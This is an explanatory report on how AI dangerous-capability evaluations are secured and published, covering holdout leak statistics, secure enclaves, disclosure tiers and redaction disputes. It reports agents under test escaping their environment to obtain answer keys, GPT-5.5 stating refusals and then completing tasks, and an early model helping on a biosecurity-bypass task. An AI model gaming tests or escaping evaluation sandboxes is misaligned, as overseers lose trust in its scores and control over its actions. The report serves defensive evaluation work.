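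Somebody also has to read the transcripts. For GPT-5.5, three SecureBio scientists held about 22 hours of open-ended conversations with the model and were the first to read its answers. Automated tests produce far more text than three people can read. Sorting that text by whether the model refused would have been a mistake with GPT-5.5, because on some agent tasks the model wrote that it couldn't help and then continued, sometimes to a complete solution. On one task, every run contained a refusal, yet the average score was above zero. The release policy for BioDisclose generally allows sharing refusals after routine screening, and these results suggest that the screening has to cover the whole transcript.

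### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall and colleagues say a privacy problem exists when one side needs information that the other wants to keep private. If this happens in both directions, the two sides have a mutual privacy problem.

An evaluator measuring a model's full ability needs a version without safeguards. The developer has good reason to restrict that version and wants assurance that the evaluator is using it only for the agreed tests. The easiest way to check is to read the prompts, which the evaluator wants to keep secret.

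Developers sometimes give testers extensive access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers models with no protection, models with full protection and several versions in between. The testers also got internal documents about the safeguards and could see the score that Anthropic's filters gave each attempt. An attacker with the same scores could adjust a request until it passed the filters, so the testers also held sensitive material.

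*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of model access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the ability to retrain the model. Each increase in access can make a test more accurate, but it also gives the evaluator more to steal or lose. Even the word probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design.

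Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing protections from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of which files each visitor opened, and rooms where visitors read documents under escort. These mostly protect the developer. Evaluators have less say, because testing is largely voluntary and a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to take part.

Some evaluators hold back their best questions. The organizers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set, which they don't publish but acknowledge has been exposed through commercial APIs. They didn't test o3 on the fully private set, which protected those puzzles but left the model's performance on them unmeasured.

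Letting the developer see more of the test can improve elicitation, because developers often know best how to get good work out of their own models. After an early audit by the organization now known as METR, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about the method. An evaluator could get much of this help by showing the developer its software and a few harmless sample questions, while withholding the real ones.

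### SecureBio's rules

SecureBio has published the rules it follows in *SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*. Six of them bear on leaks.

| Practice | What it helps prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout sets, shared with no outside organization | A developer tuning its model to the entire test | Exposure when the evaluator runs the holdout through a developer's API |
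| Canary strings in the test files | Whole files spreading across the web unnoticed | Paraphrases, and copies without the marker |
| No solutions or scoring information for firms | Training on checked answers, and leaks of the answer key through a firm | Correct answers that the model writes itself |
| Overall scores only | A firm picking out the questions its model failed | Clues from comparing many versions of a model |
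| A ban on training on any part of the test | Deliberate training by firms that keep their word | Accidents, and breaches that the evaluator can't see |
| The right to change or decline a test | Tests with too little protection against harmful use | Whatever the test would have revealed about the model |

The holdout rule is the hardest to keep, because testing a proprietary model through an API sends every holdout question to the developer's servers. SecureBio says it regularly tests models on its holdout sets, but doesn't explain how it limits this exposure. Evaluators could divide the holdout into parts and retire each part after one use, though smaller parts give less reliable scores.

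Canary strings have a similar gap. The marker is in the test file, so if the evaluator sends only the text of each question, the developer's logs contain the questions without the marker. Adding the marker to every prompt would help an honest developer filter the logs out of its training data, but it might also show the model that it is being tested, which could change how it behaves.

Withholding solutions helps most with the questions the model gets wrong. If a model answers 70% of a test correctly, the developer's servers have already handled those correct answers, although nothing there shows which answers are correct. The solutions to the other 30% would teach the model the most, and the developer can't get them from its logs.

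SecureBio says its procedures protect against harmful misuse even if a firm breaks its contract. That is plausible for the answer key, because the firm never receives it. The ban on training is weaker, since SecureBio can enforce it only if it finds out about a breach.

The right to decline a test matters most for agent tasks and open-ended conversations, which can produce hazardous transcripts. But if SecureBio declines, the developer may use a less careful evaluator or none and release the model anyway, and SecureBio may lose early access to the next model.

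### Checking whether questions have leaked

Benchmark data leaks into training data often enough to justify regular checks. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. It also cites a 2026 study in which the resulting boost to scores grew with the amount of leaked data and the size of the model.

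A holdout set lets an evaluator estimate the size of a leak. Suppose a model scores 70% on questions that the evaluator has shared with developers and 60% on a holdout set of equal difficulty. Assume that a fraction *l* of the shared questions has leaked and that the model always answers those correctly. On the rest, it does as well as on the holdout, where its score is *h*. Its score on the shared set, *s*, is then:

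*s* = *l* + (1 − *l*)*h* = *h* + *l*(1 − *h*)

With these figures, 0.70 = 0.60 + 0.40*l*, so *l* is 0.25. If the evaluator has shared 300 questions, about 75 have leaked.

The gap could also be luck, because a model may happen to find one set of questions easier. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences. For a gap between two sets with *n*ₛ and *n*ₕ questions, it is approximately:

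√[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*ₛ + *h*(1 − *h*)/*n*ₕ]

With 300 shared questions and 100 in the holdout, the standard error of the gap is 5.6 percentage points, so a 10-point gap is about 1.8 standard errors. If nothing had leaked, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 4% of the time. With 300 holdout questions, the standard error falls to 3.9 points and the same gap is about 2.6 standard errors, which chance would produce about 0.5% of the time.

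The difference matters to an evaluator that tests many models. If it checked 20 models that had seen none of the questions and treated any gap of at least 1.8 standard errors as a leak, it would have about an even chance of wrongly accusing at least one developer. A cutoff of 2.6 would reduce that chance to about 9%.

A larger holdout gives only a rough estimate of how much has leaked. The plausible range for *l* is zero to about 44% with 100 holdout questions, and about 6% to 40% with 300. Smaller leaks are easy to miss. If 60 of the 300 shared questions had leaked, an evaluator with 300 holdout questions and a cutoff of two standard errors would notice the leak only about half the time.

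Asking the same questions repeatedly doesn't solve this. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's virology score as 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points, which presumably reflects how much the score varied between runs. A different set of 322 questions could easily change the score by two or three points. A leak check compares different sets of questions, so it has to allow for this larger variation.

The estimate also depends on the assumptions:

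- **The two sets are equally hard.** If earlier models with no access to the questions typically scored 5 points higher on the shared set, the new model's expected score there is 65%, not 60%. The estimated leak falls from 25% to about 14%.
- **The model always gets leaked questions right.** If it gets only 80% of them right, the same 10-point gap implies that half of the shared set has leaked.
- **The model still has room to improve.** If it scores 90% on the holdout, a 25% leak raises its shared score by only 2.5 points, which would be hard to tell from chance.
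- **The holdout hasn't leaked.** If both sets have leaked to the same extent, the gap disappears and the evaluator sees nothing wrong.

A large gap is therefore a good reason to investigate, for instance by asking the developer to search its training data, but a small gap is only weak evidence that the questions are still secret.

### Testing inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave offers a way to run the test without either side seeing the other's material. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts whatever it is working on, so even the company that owns the machine shouldn't be able to read it. In the version that Trask and colleagues describe, a test has five main steps:

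1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip and publishes a certificate, so that outsiders can recognize the chip's digital signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The chip signs a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the software in the enclave. The developer and the evaluator each compare it with the fingerprint of the software they agreed to use.
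4. If the fingerprints match, the developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections.
5. The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The fifth step is hard because each side wants to inspect the other's code to make sure it doesn't copy anything out of the enclave, but that code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide the sensitive parts. The software would then confirm that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

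OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried an early version with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the partners used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of the institute's private questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds of computing.

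*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the pilot as practice for a test with real secrets. The pilot showed that two organizations could complete the procedure together, but it couldn't show whether either would trust the system with something valuable. The evaluator could still see the model's architecture.

In the 2026 pilot, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent group, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered several kinds of harm, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model on its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation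 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

Trask and colleagues list some gaps in this guarantee. Part of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and rewriting it would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI couldn't have all of it inspected or checked against the approved list. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly and compare the two versions. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement.

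Google's several roles are a bigger weakness. An enclave is supposed to be safe as long as the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer don't work together against the user. In this pilot, AVERI was hiding its prompts from Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that checked the chip's signature. Nothing suggests that Google abused these roles, and secretly reading the prompts would still have been much harder than reading an ordinary API log. But an evaluator with more hazardous questions would do better to rent the enclave from an unrelated company and check the signature independently. The 2024 pilot came closer to this because it ran on Microsoft's cloud, but it involved no secrets.

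The pilot also does not show whether enclaves can handle the tests that matter most. Flash Lite ran on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many working together, and the timing of messages between those processors could reveal something about the model's design. AILuminate mainly tests whether a model gives harmful responses, not how much it could help an expert with a weapon. A long agent task would need tools, and every connection to a tool is another way for data to get out.

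An enclave protects data only while it stays inside. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and marked them, so the transcripts then needed ordinary safeguards. An evaluator could instead mark the answers inside the enclave and take out only the scores, but nobody could then investigate a surprising result.

### Which arrangements are in use

The table sets out the main arrangements and how far each had got by late 2026.

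| Arrangement | Who could read the questions | Who holds the model's weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's API, with a contract | The evaluator, and the developer if it looks | The developer | In regular use |
| The evaluator runs the model itself | The evaluator | The evaluator | In use for models with public weights |
| A classified government environment | Cleared staff | The government environment has a copy or a secure connection | In use for some national security tests |
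| A secure enclave | The evaluator, if the protections work | The developer, if the protections work | Pilots in 2024 and 2026 |
| A neutral intermediary that sees both sides | The evaluator and the intermediary | The developer, with access for the intermediary | Proposal |
| Cryptographic proof that an API keeps no logs | The evaluator, if the proof is sound | The developer | Proposal |
| Purpose-built chips that release only the result | The evaluator | The developer | Proposal, though enclaves are an early version |

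A neutral intermediary needs no new technology, but both sides have to trust it, and developers would give up some control. A proof that nobody is logging prompts would suit existing APIs best, but in 2025 Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the purpose-built chips. These chips could also prove that the evaluator was testing the right model. Otherwise, a developer could submit one version for testing and release another.

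NIST, the US standards agency, has announced a collaboration with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers' and data owners' material. It plans to use the findings to develop voluntary standards, which could speed up legal agreements and code review. Trask and colleagues found that these now cause more delay than computing does. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time.

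Until enclaves can run the largest models, evaluators will probably keep using APIs for most tests. Saving enclaves for the holdout set would make sense, because that set loses the most value if a developer sees it. It is also one of the easiest tests to run in an enclave, since it has a few hundred questions and needs no tools.

### Guarding against the model under test

Fast Company Middle East reported that OpenAI agents under test escaped a secure environment in July 2026 and obtained the correct answers without solving the problems. Evaluators therefore also have to secure the answers against the model being tested.

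Unlike a model that only answers questions, an agent may be able to search for the answer key, using a command line, files and sometimes internet access. The evaluator should therefore keep the answer key and marking program on a separate machine that the agent can't reach, and copy the agent's work there only after the run has ended. The evaluator should also keep passwords and access keys out of the agent's reach, because the agent could use them to get into that machine. In sensitive tests, an agent that escaped its test environment could also leak hazardous information.

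Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help catch tampering by a model. If the model tried to alter its own weights or the software around it, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop. But the chip takes the fingerprint as the software loads, so an agent that later exploited a flaw in approved software might leave the fingerprint unchanged.

Governments are working on the same problem. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*, a call for information, lists harm done by autonomous agents among possible attacks, alongside the theft of models and data. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an update on security changes to its evaluations of dangerous capabilities and the work that remained.

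### The GPT-6.2 exercise with two experts

An evaluator can also limit leaks by using fewer people and writing less down. OpenAI did this with the two pandemic experts, holding the exercise in a secure environment and keeping it within the testing group. According to the system card passage that Turner quotes, the experts recorded their overall verdict in an internal report. They judged GPT-6.2 Astra weak at threat ideation because it struggled to combine known biological concepts into creative or novel scenarios.

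Short, open-ended prompts leave no detailed question set to steal. OpenAI already controlled the model, so it did not need to send anything to another company. The sensitive material was the model's output. However, the verdict depends on two people's judgment of transcripts that nobody else can read. OpenAI could let an outside specialist read a sample of the transcripts in the same secure environment and give a separate verdict, which would add only one person to the group that knows the details.

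## Reporting results without spreading the hazard

Suppose a developer announces that its new model can't help a beginner make a weapon because it scored 40% on a private virology test. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know what the test measures, how many questions it has and how well human experts do on it. Refusals can lower a score, so the reader also needs to know whether the model's safeguards were on. It also helps to know what score would have led the developer to a different conclusion.

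An attacker would learn almost nothing from those details, but far more from the questions, the answer key or scores broken down by topic. It is harder to decide whether to publish elicitation methods, because readers need them to judge whether a low score means the model lacks the ability, but attackers could copy them.

Leaving out a harmless detail, such as how human experts scored, can make a result almost meaningless. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six tests only with those of other Gemini models. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is rough because the experts took a harder version of one test, but readers can learn far more about the danger from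 it than from a comparison with an older model.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sets out what the large developers think they should publish about biological tests. In it, an asterisk marks information whose tier may depend on the result.

| Tier | Who may see it | What belongs there |
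|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | Research question, general field, outline of the methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested*, sample tasks*, method of analysis*, main findings*, results on public benchmarks, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and trusted researchers | Full threat models*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results*, outline of elicitation methods* |
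| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the model's risks | Specific weaknesses in a model*, training data used to improve a model's score, private datasets |

Private datasets are in the most restricted tier. The Forum would share them only with developers, evaluators and national security officials who need them for a decision, although evaluators could pass them to trusted networks in some cases. Detailed methods are in Tier 2, so a trusted researcher could learn how someone built a test without receiving the questions.

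The Forum gives both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy. A company's own benchmark can count as too "proprietary" to publish, even if its questions are harmless. A reader who knows only that a test is in Tier 2 or 3 therefore can't tell whether it is restricted for safety or commercial reasons.

The Forum is cautious by default and would share information more widely only with high confidence that doing so won't create a hazard. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), instead makes publishing as much as possible the default, with evaluators deciding deliberately what to withhold. Both would keep an answer key secret and publish a sample size. They differ over details whose danger nobody has established, and government evaluators who met in February 2026 still considered this an open question, according to UK AISI.

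### When the tier depends on the result

A developer can normally name the model it tested. The Forum would withhold the name if the test reveals a weakness that attackers could exploit, because the name would show them which model to target. Its guidance is less clear about models already on the market. In one passage, it favours naming them even at some risk, because outside security experts could then help fix the problem. In another, it rules out naming any model with a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk.

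Some experts whom the Forum consulted want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The details of a test that found no such ability reveal less that could be misused, and outsiders need them to check the claim. If the model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

The flaw in this approach is that leaving out a detail can itself be informative. If a developer publishes scores on the same five topics for every model and then omits one for its newest, readers will guess why. The developer can avoid this by fixing the public topics in advance and making them broad enough to publish even after a bad result. It could still add detail to support a claim that a model is incapable. Without that detail, readers would learn only that the developer wasn't making this claim, which they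 would know anyway from the published risk level.

### The disagreement over elicitation

The Forum put elicitation methods in Tier 2. Many of the experts thought developers should publish them, but there wasn't enough consensus to move them to Tier 1. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the number of hours testers spent improving a model's performance, or general principles such as giving the model tools.

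The number of hours testers worked is a weak measure, since they could spend 200 hours on a poor method. A developer could also publish how the score changed as the testers worked. If it rose from 40% to 60% and then stayed there through the last 50 hours, readers would have some reason to think the testers were near the limit of what they could draw out. Readers still wouldn't know whether a different method would have done better. Checking that would require reading the prompts or trying new ones on the same model.

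### What STREAM asks of developers

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of 28 criteria for what to publish about chemical and biological benchmarks. Twenty-three outside experts commented on drafts. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The information has to be in the report itself, so readers don't have to look up a human baseline in another paper.

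Some of the criteria concern the developer's reasoning. For full credit, a developer must state which scores would indicate that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. Other criteria cover how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results meant.

A developer can leave sensitive details out of its report without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. It can also redact most of a sample question. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen and the method but show the length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty ranking. The reader can still see that a good answer takes several steps and hundreds of words, and that the question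 is about average in difficulty for the test.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a useless test. The independent party's statement has a similar limit if it confirms only that the developer handed over the details. The statement would be more useful if the reviewer described what they read and said whether it supports the developer's claim.

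Reed and colleagues, two of whom were lead authors of STREAM, applied the standard to three reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in spring 2025, before it existed. Of the 23 criteria they compared, 16 were partly met by at least one report and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or specific conditions under which the developer would accept that its conclusion was wrong.

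The missing example questions are hard to excuse on safety grounds. The Forum had recommended in March 2025 that every benchmark report include one, redacted if necessary, and all three companies belong to the Forum. One of Anthropic's private tests of biological weapons knowledge had 33 questions, so a reader can work out that a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. But Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether the questions tested memory for facts or the ability to plan.

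### What AEF-1 asks of independent evaluators

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators. It covers the terms on which outside organizations test a developer's model, as well as what they report. Charnock and colleagues note that it requires evaluators to have enough technical access for whatever they are testing, but doesn't specify when a test needs each kind of access.

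SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published how it applies the rules on sensitive information. It withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property. To decide what is hazardous, it checks the material against the BioTIER prompts that models should refuse, consults people in universities, civil society and government, or both. It states whether each redaction materially affects its conclusions. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove a result because it makes their model look bad.

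Evaluators who redact a public report could say whether the cuts affected their conclusions and, separately, whether readers can reach the same conclusions from what remains. The second answer would show readers how much they have to take on trust. METR's Lucas Sato listed what the organization had cut from its public evaluation of GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions. Readers can't tell from that statement whether the remaining material is enough to support those conclusions.

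### Omissions that secrecy doesn't explain

In 2025, Epoch AI accepted that developers have good reasons to keep some details of biological tests private, but doubted that those reasons explained every omission. Its main example was Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic measured uplift as a multiple of the score people got with the internet alone, which was 25%, and set its threshold for significant additional risk at a fivefold improvement.

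A fivefold improvement on a score of 25% would be 125%. If the maximum score was 100%, the largest possible improvement was fourfold, and no model could have crossed the threshold. If scores could go above 100%, the threshold might have been sensible. Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell which was true. Publishing the maximum score seems unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

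Epoch AI also found that developers often left out how they had elicited a model's abilities, whether they thought the effort was sufficient, and who did the red-teaming. The problem extends beyond biology. *Audit Cards* (2025), a study of AI evaluation reports, found that most omitted the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had to the model.

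Such gaps can hide a weak test even when no one intends to deceive. OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, which requires finding every correct answer, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%. OpenAI wasn't concealing anything, since it had stated which format it used and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended one. But a reader who wasn't warned that the format was easier would have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology.

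Secrecy can also protect a company's commercial interests. In November 2026, METR published a heavily redacted report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

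That report wasn't about weapons, but a developer could have the same two motives for redacting a biology test. Even if both are sincere, readers can't tell which one explains a particular gap. An evaluator could help by labelling each cut as a hazard or a trade secret. If most of the cuts were trade secrets, there would be little safety reason to withhold them.

### Harmless details that add up

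Developers have a serious reply to this criticism. Suppose one report names a model, another gives its scores by topic, and a third describes the kind of tool that most improved its answers. None contains a fact about a pathogen, but an attacker who read all three would learn which model to use, what to ask it about and how to get better answers. ISED therefore advises evaluators to consider what people could infer from information before sharing it, especially when it concerns ways around a model's safeguards.

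A finding can also be dangerous in itself, even with the methods redacted. The Forum would usually publish a test's main findings, but makes an exception for any finding that confirms a specific new biological threat.

This reply justifies caution about topics and methods, but not hiding the range of a score, which doesn't help an attacker even combined with other details. Whether to identify the red-teamers is a harder question, because publishing their names could expose them to people who want their knowledge, but a developer could describe their qualifications instead. A reasonable test for withholding a detail is whether the developer can explain, at least privately to an outside reviewer, how an attacker would use it.

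For a hazardous dataset, ISED recommends publishing how the team created and checked it, along with a general description and perhaps some artificial examples. Readers could then judge whether the team knew the subject and whether anyone had verified the answers.

### What SecureBio published about GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, published on December 2, 2026, shows how much an evaluator can disclose. It includes the dates of the testing, so readers can see that SecureBio had only four days with the model before giving OpenAI preliminary findings. SecureBio received access on October 26, received updated versions of the model on November 6, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release.

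SecureBio also describes the safeguards on the versions it tested. One version had OpenAI's biological filters switched off but was still trained to refuse, a "railfree" version had neither protection, and others had all the safeguards that ordinary users would encounter. Readers can therefore tell whether a score measures the model's ability or the help a user would get.

The full technical report covers the methods, their limitations and the results on every benchmark. It also notes that OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, while SecureBio kept control of the methodology. The report reviews the assessment against AEF-1, but SecureBio did this review itself, so it is a useful disclosure but not an independent check.

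SecureBio could even publish a weakness. On one agent task about getting past a biosecurity safeguard, the early version with its filters off refused only 2.1% of requests, while comparable versions of earlier models had refused them all. The model sometimes swapped a dangerous input for a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio warned that the same help might work with a harmful input. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

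OpenAI had fixed the weakness before the public learned of it, and it had never affected the versions with full safeguards. Publishing it therefore gave attackers little and showed readers that outside testing had led to a change. But readers still can't see the questions or transcripts, so they have to trust SecureBio's grading.

### Outside reviewers who see the evidence

A vetted reviewer can read material withheld from the public and publish an opinion on it. METR (2025) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR compared the redacted and unredacted drafts to judge whether the public version gave a fair account, and it obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. It also asked Anthropic to confirm some assumptions that the report's argument depended on, but couldn't publish the answers when its review came out.

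METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, but thought the evidence in the company's February 2026 risk report was inadequate to establish this. A simple statement of approval would have hidden that problem. Anthropic's argument also relied substantially on evidence it hadn't made public, but METR didn't examine whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

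A company can still limit what a reviewer tells the public. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement, in the November report on Anthropic's research, that the redacted material included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that the redactions also limited how precisely METR could communicate its estimates. Readers knew METR's conclusions and knew that they couldn't fully check them.

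None of these reviews concerned weapons. Reviewing a biological test would also require specialists whom both the developer and the public trust with hazardous material.

Reviewers' independence matters more when nobody else can see the evidence. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports a California lawmaker's concern that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess. In September 2026, California passed two laws. One sets standards for independent verifiers, and the other creates a registry of evaluators.

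AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars the developer from controlling them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its checklist misses too much. The checklist covers whether staff on an evaluation currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or are discussing a job there. One evaluator on METR's November assessment was in such talks with Anthropic, and METR could still correctly answer "No" on current employment. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

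Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard can't stop evaluators from worrying that a harsh report will cost them future access. A legal right to inspect would help more than a disclosure rule, and so would funding that continues after an unfavourable report.

### Delayed publication and public summaries

Delaying publication works best when the danger is temporary. The Forum would allow wider sharing of a model's weakness once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A long delay can be unnecessary if the developer fixes the weakness quickly. SecureBio, for example, published its finding about GPT-6.2 Astra 33 days after first reporting it to OpenAI.

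A fixed 12-month delay would make many findings too late to be useful. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and had tested three newer OpenAI models by November. Results on GPT-5.5 published a year later would have appeared long after the decisions they were meant to inform. Waiting also doesn't make some information safer to publish. An answer key for a difficult laboratory step will be about as dangerous next year, and nobody can patch the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

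Trade secrets do lose value with time, so an expiry date suits them better. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter calling for a "time-limited redaction process" restricted to a few interests, including intellectual property, privacy and public safety. "Time-limited" could mean that companies have a deadline for requesting redactions or that the redactions themselves expire. Only an expiry date would eventually let outsiders see the redacted evidence.

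Publishing a summary of a secret report is possible immediately and reveals the least. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for high-level summaries alongside detailed model reports, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the White House in a letter to publish its secret testing framework, but accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it.

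A summary can mislead because its writer chooses what to leave out. A developer could accurately report that a panel rated its model below a threshold without mentioning that one of the three experts disagreed. A reviewer who has read the full report could sign the summary to confirm that it is fair, but only if the developer lets the reviewer add objections. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies to let evaluators disclose how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. If the reason for an objection is hazardous, the summary can still state how many experts objected and what rating each would have given.
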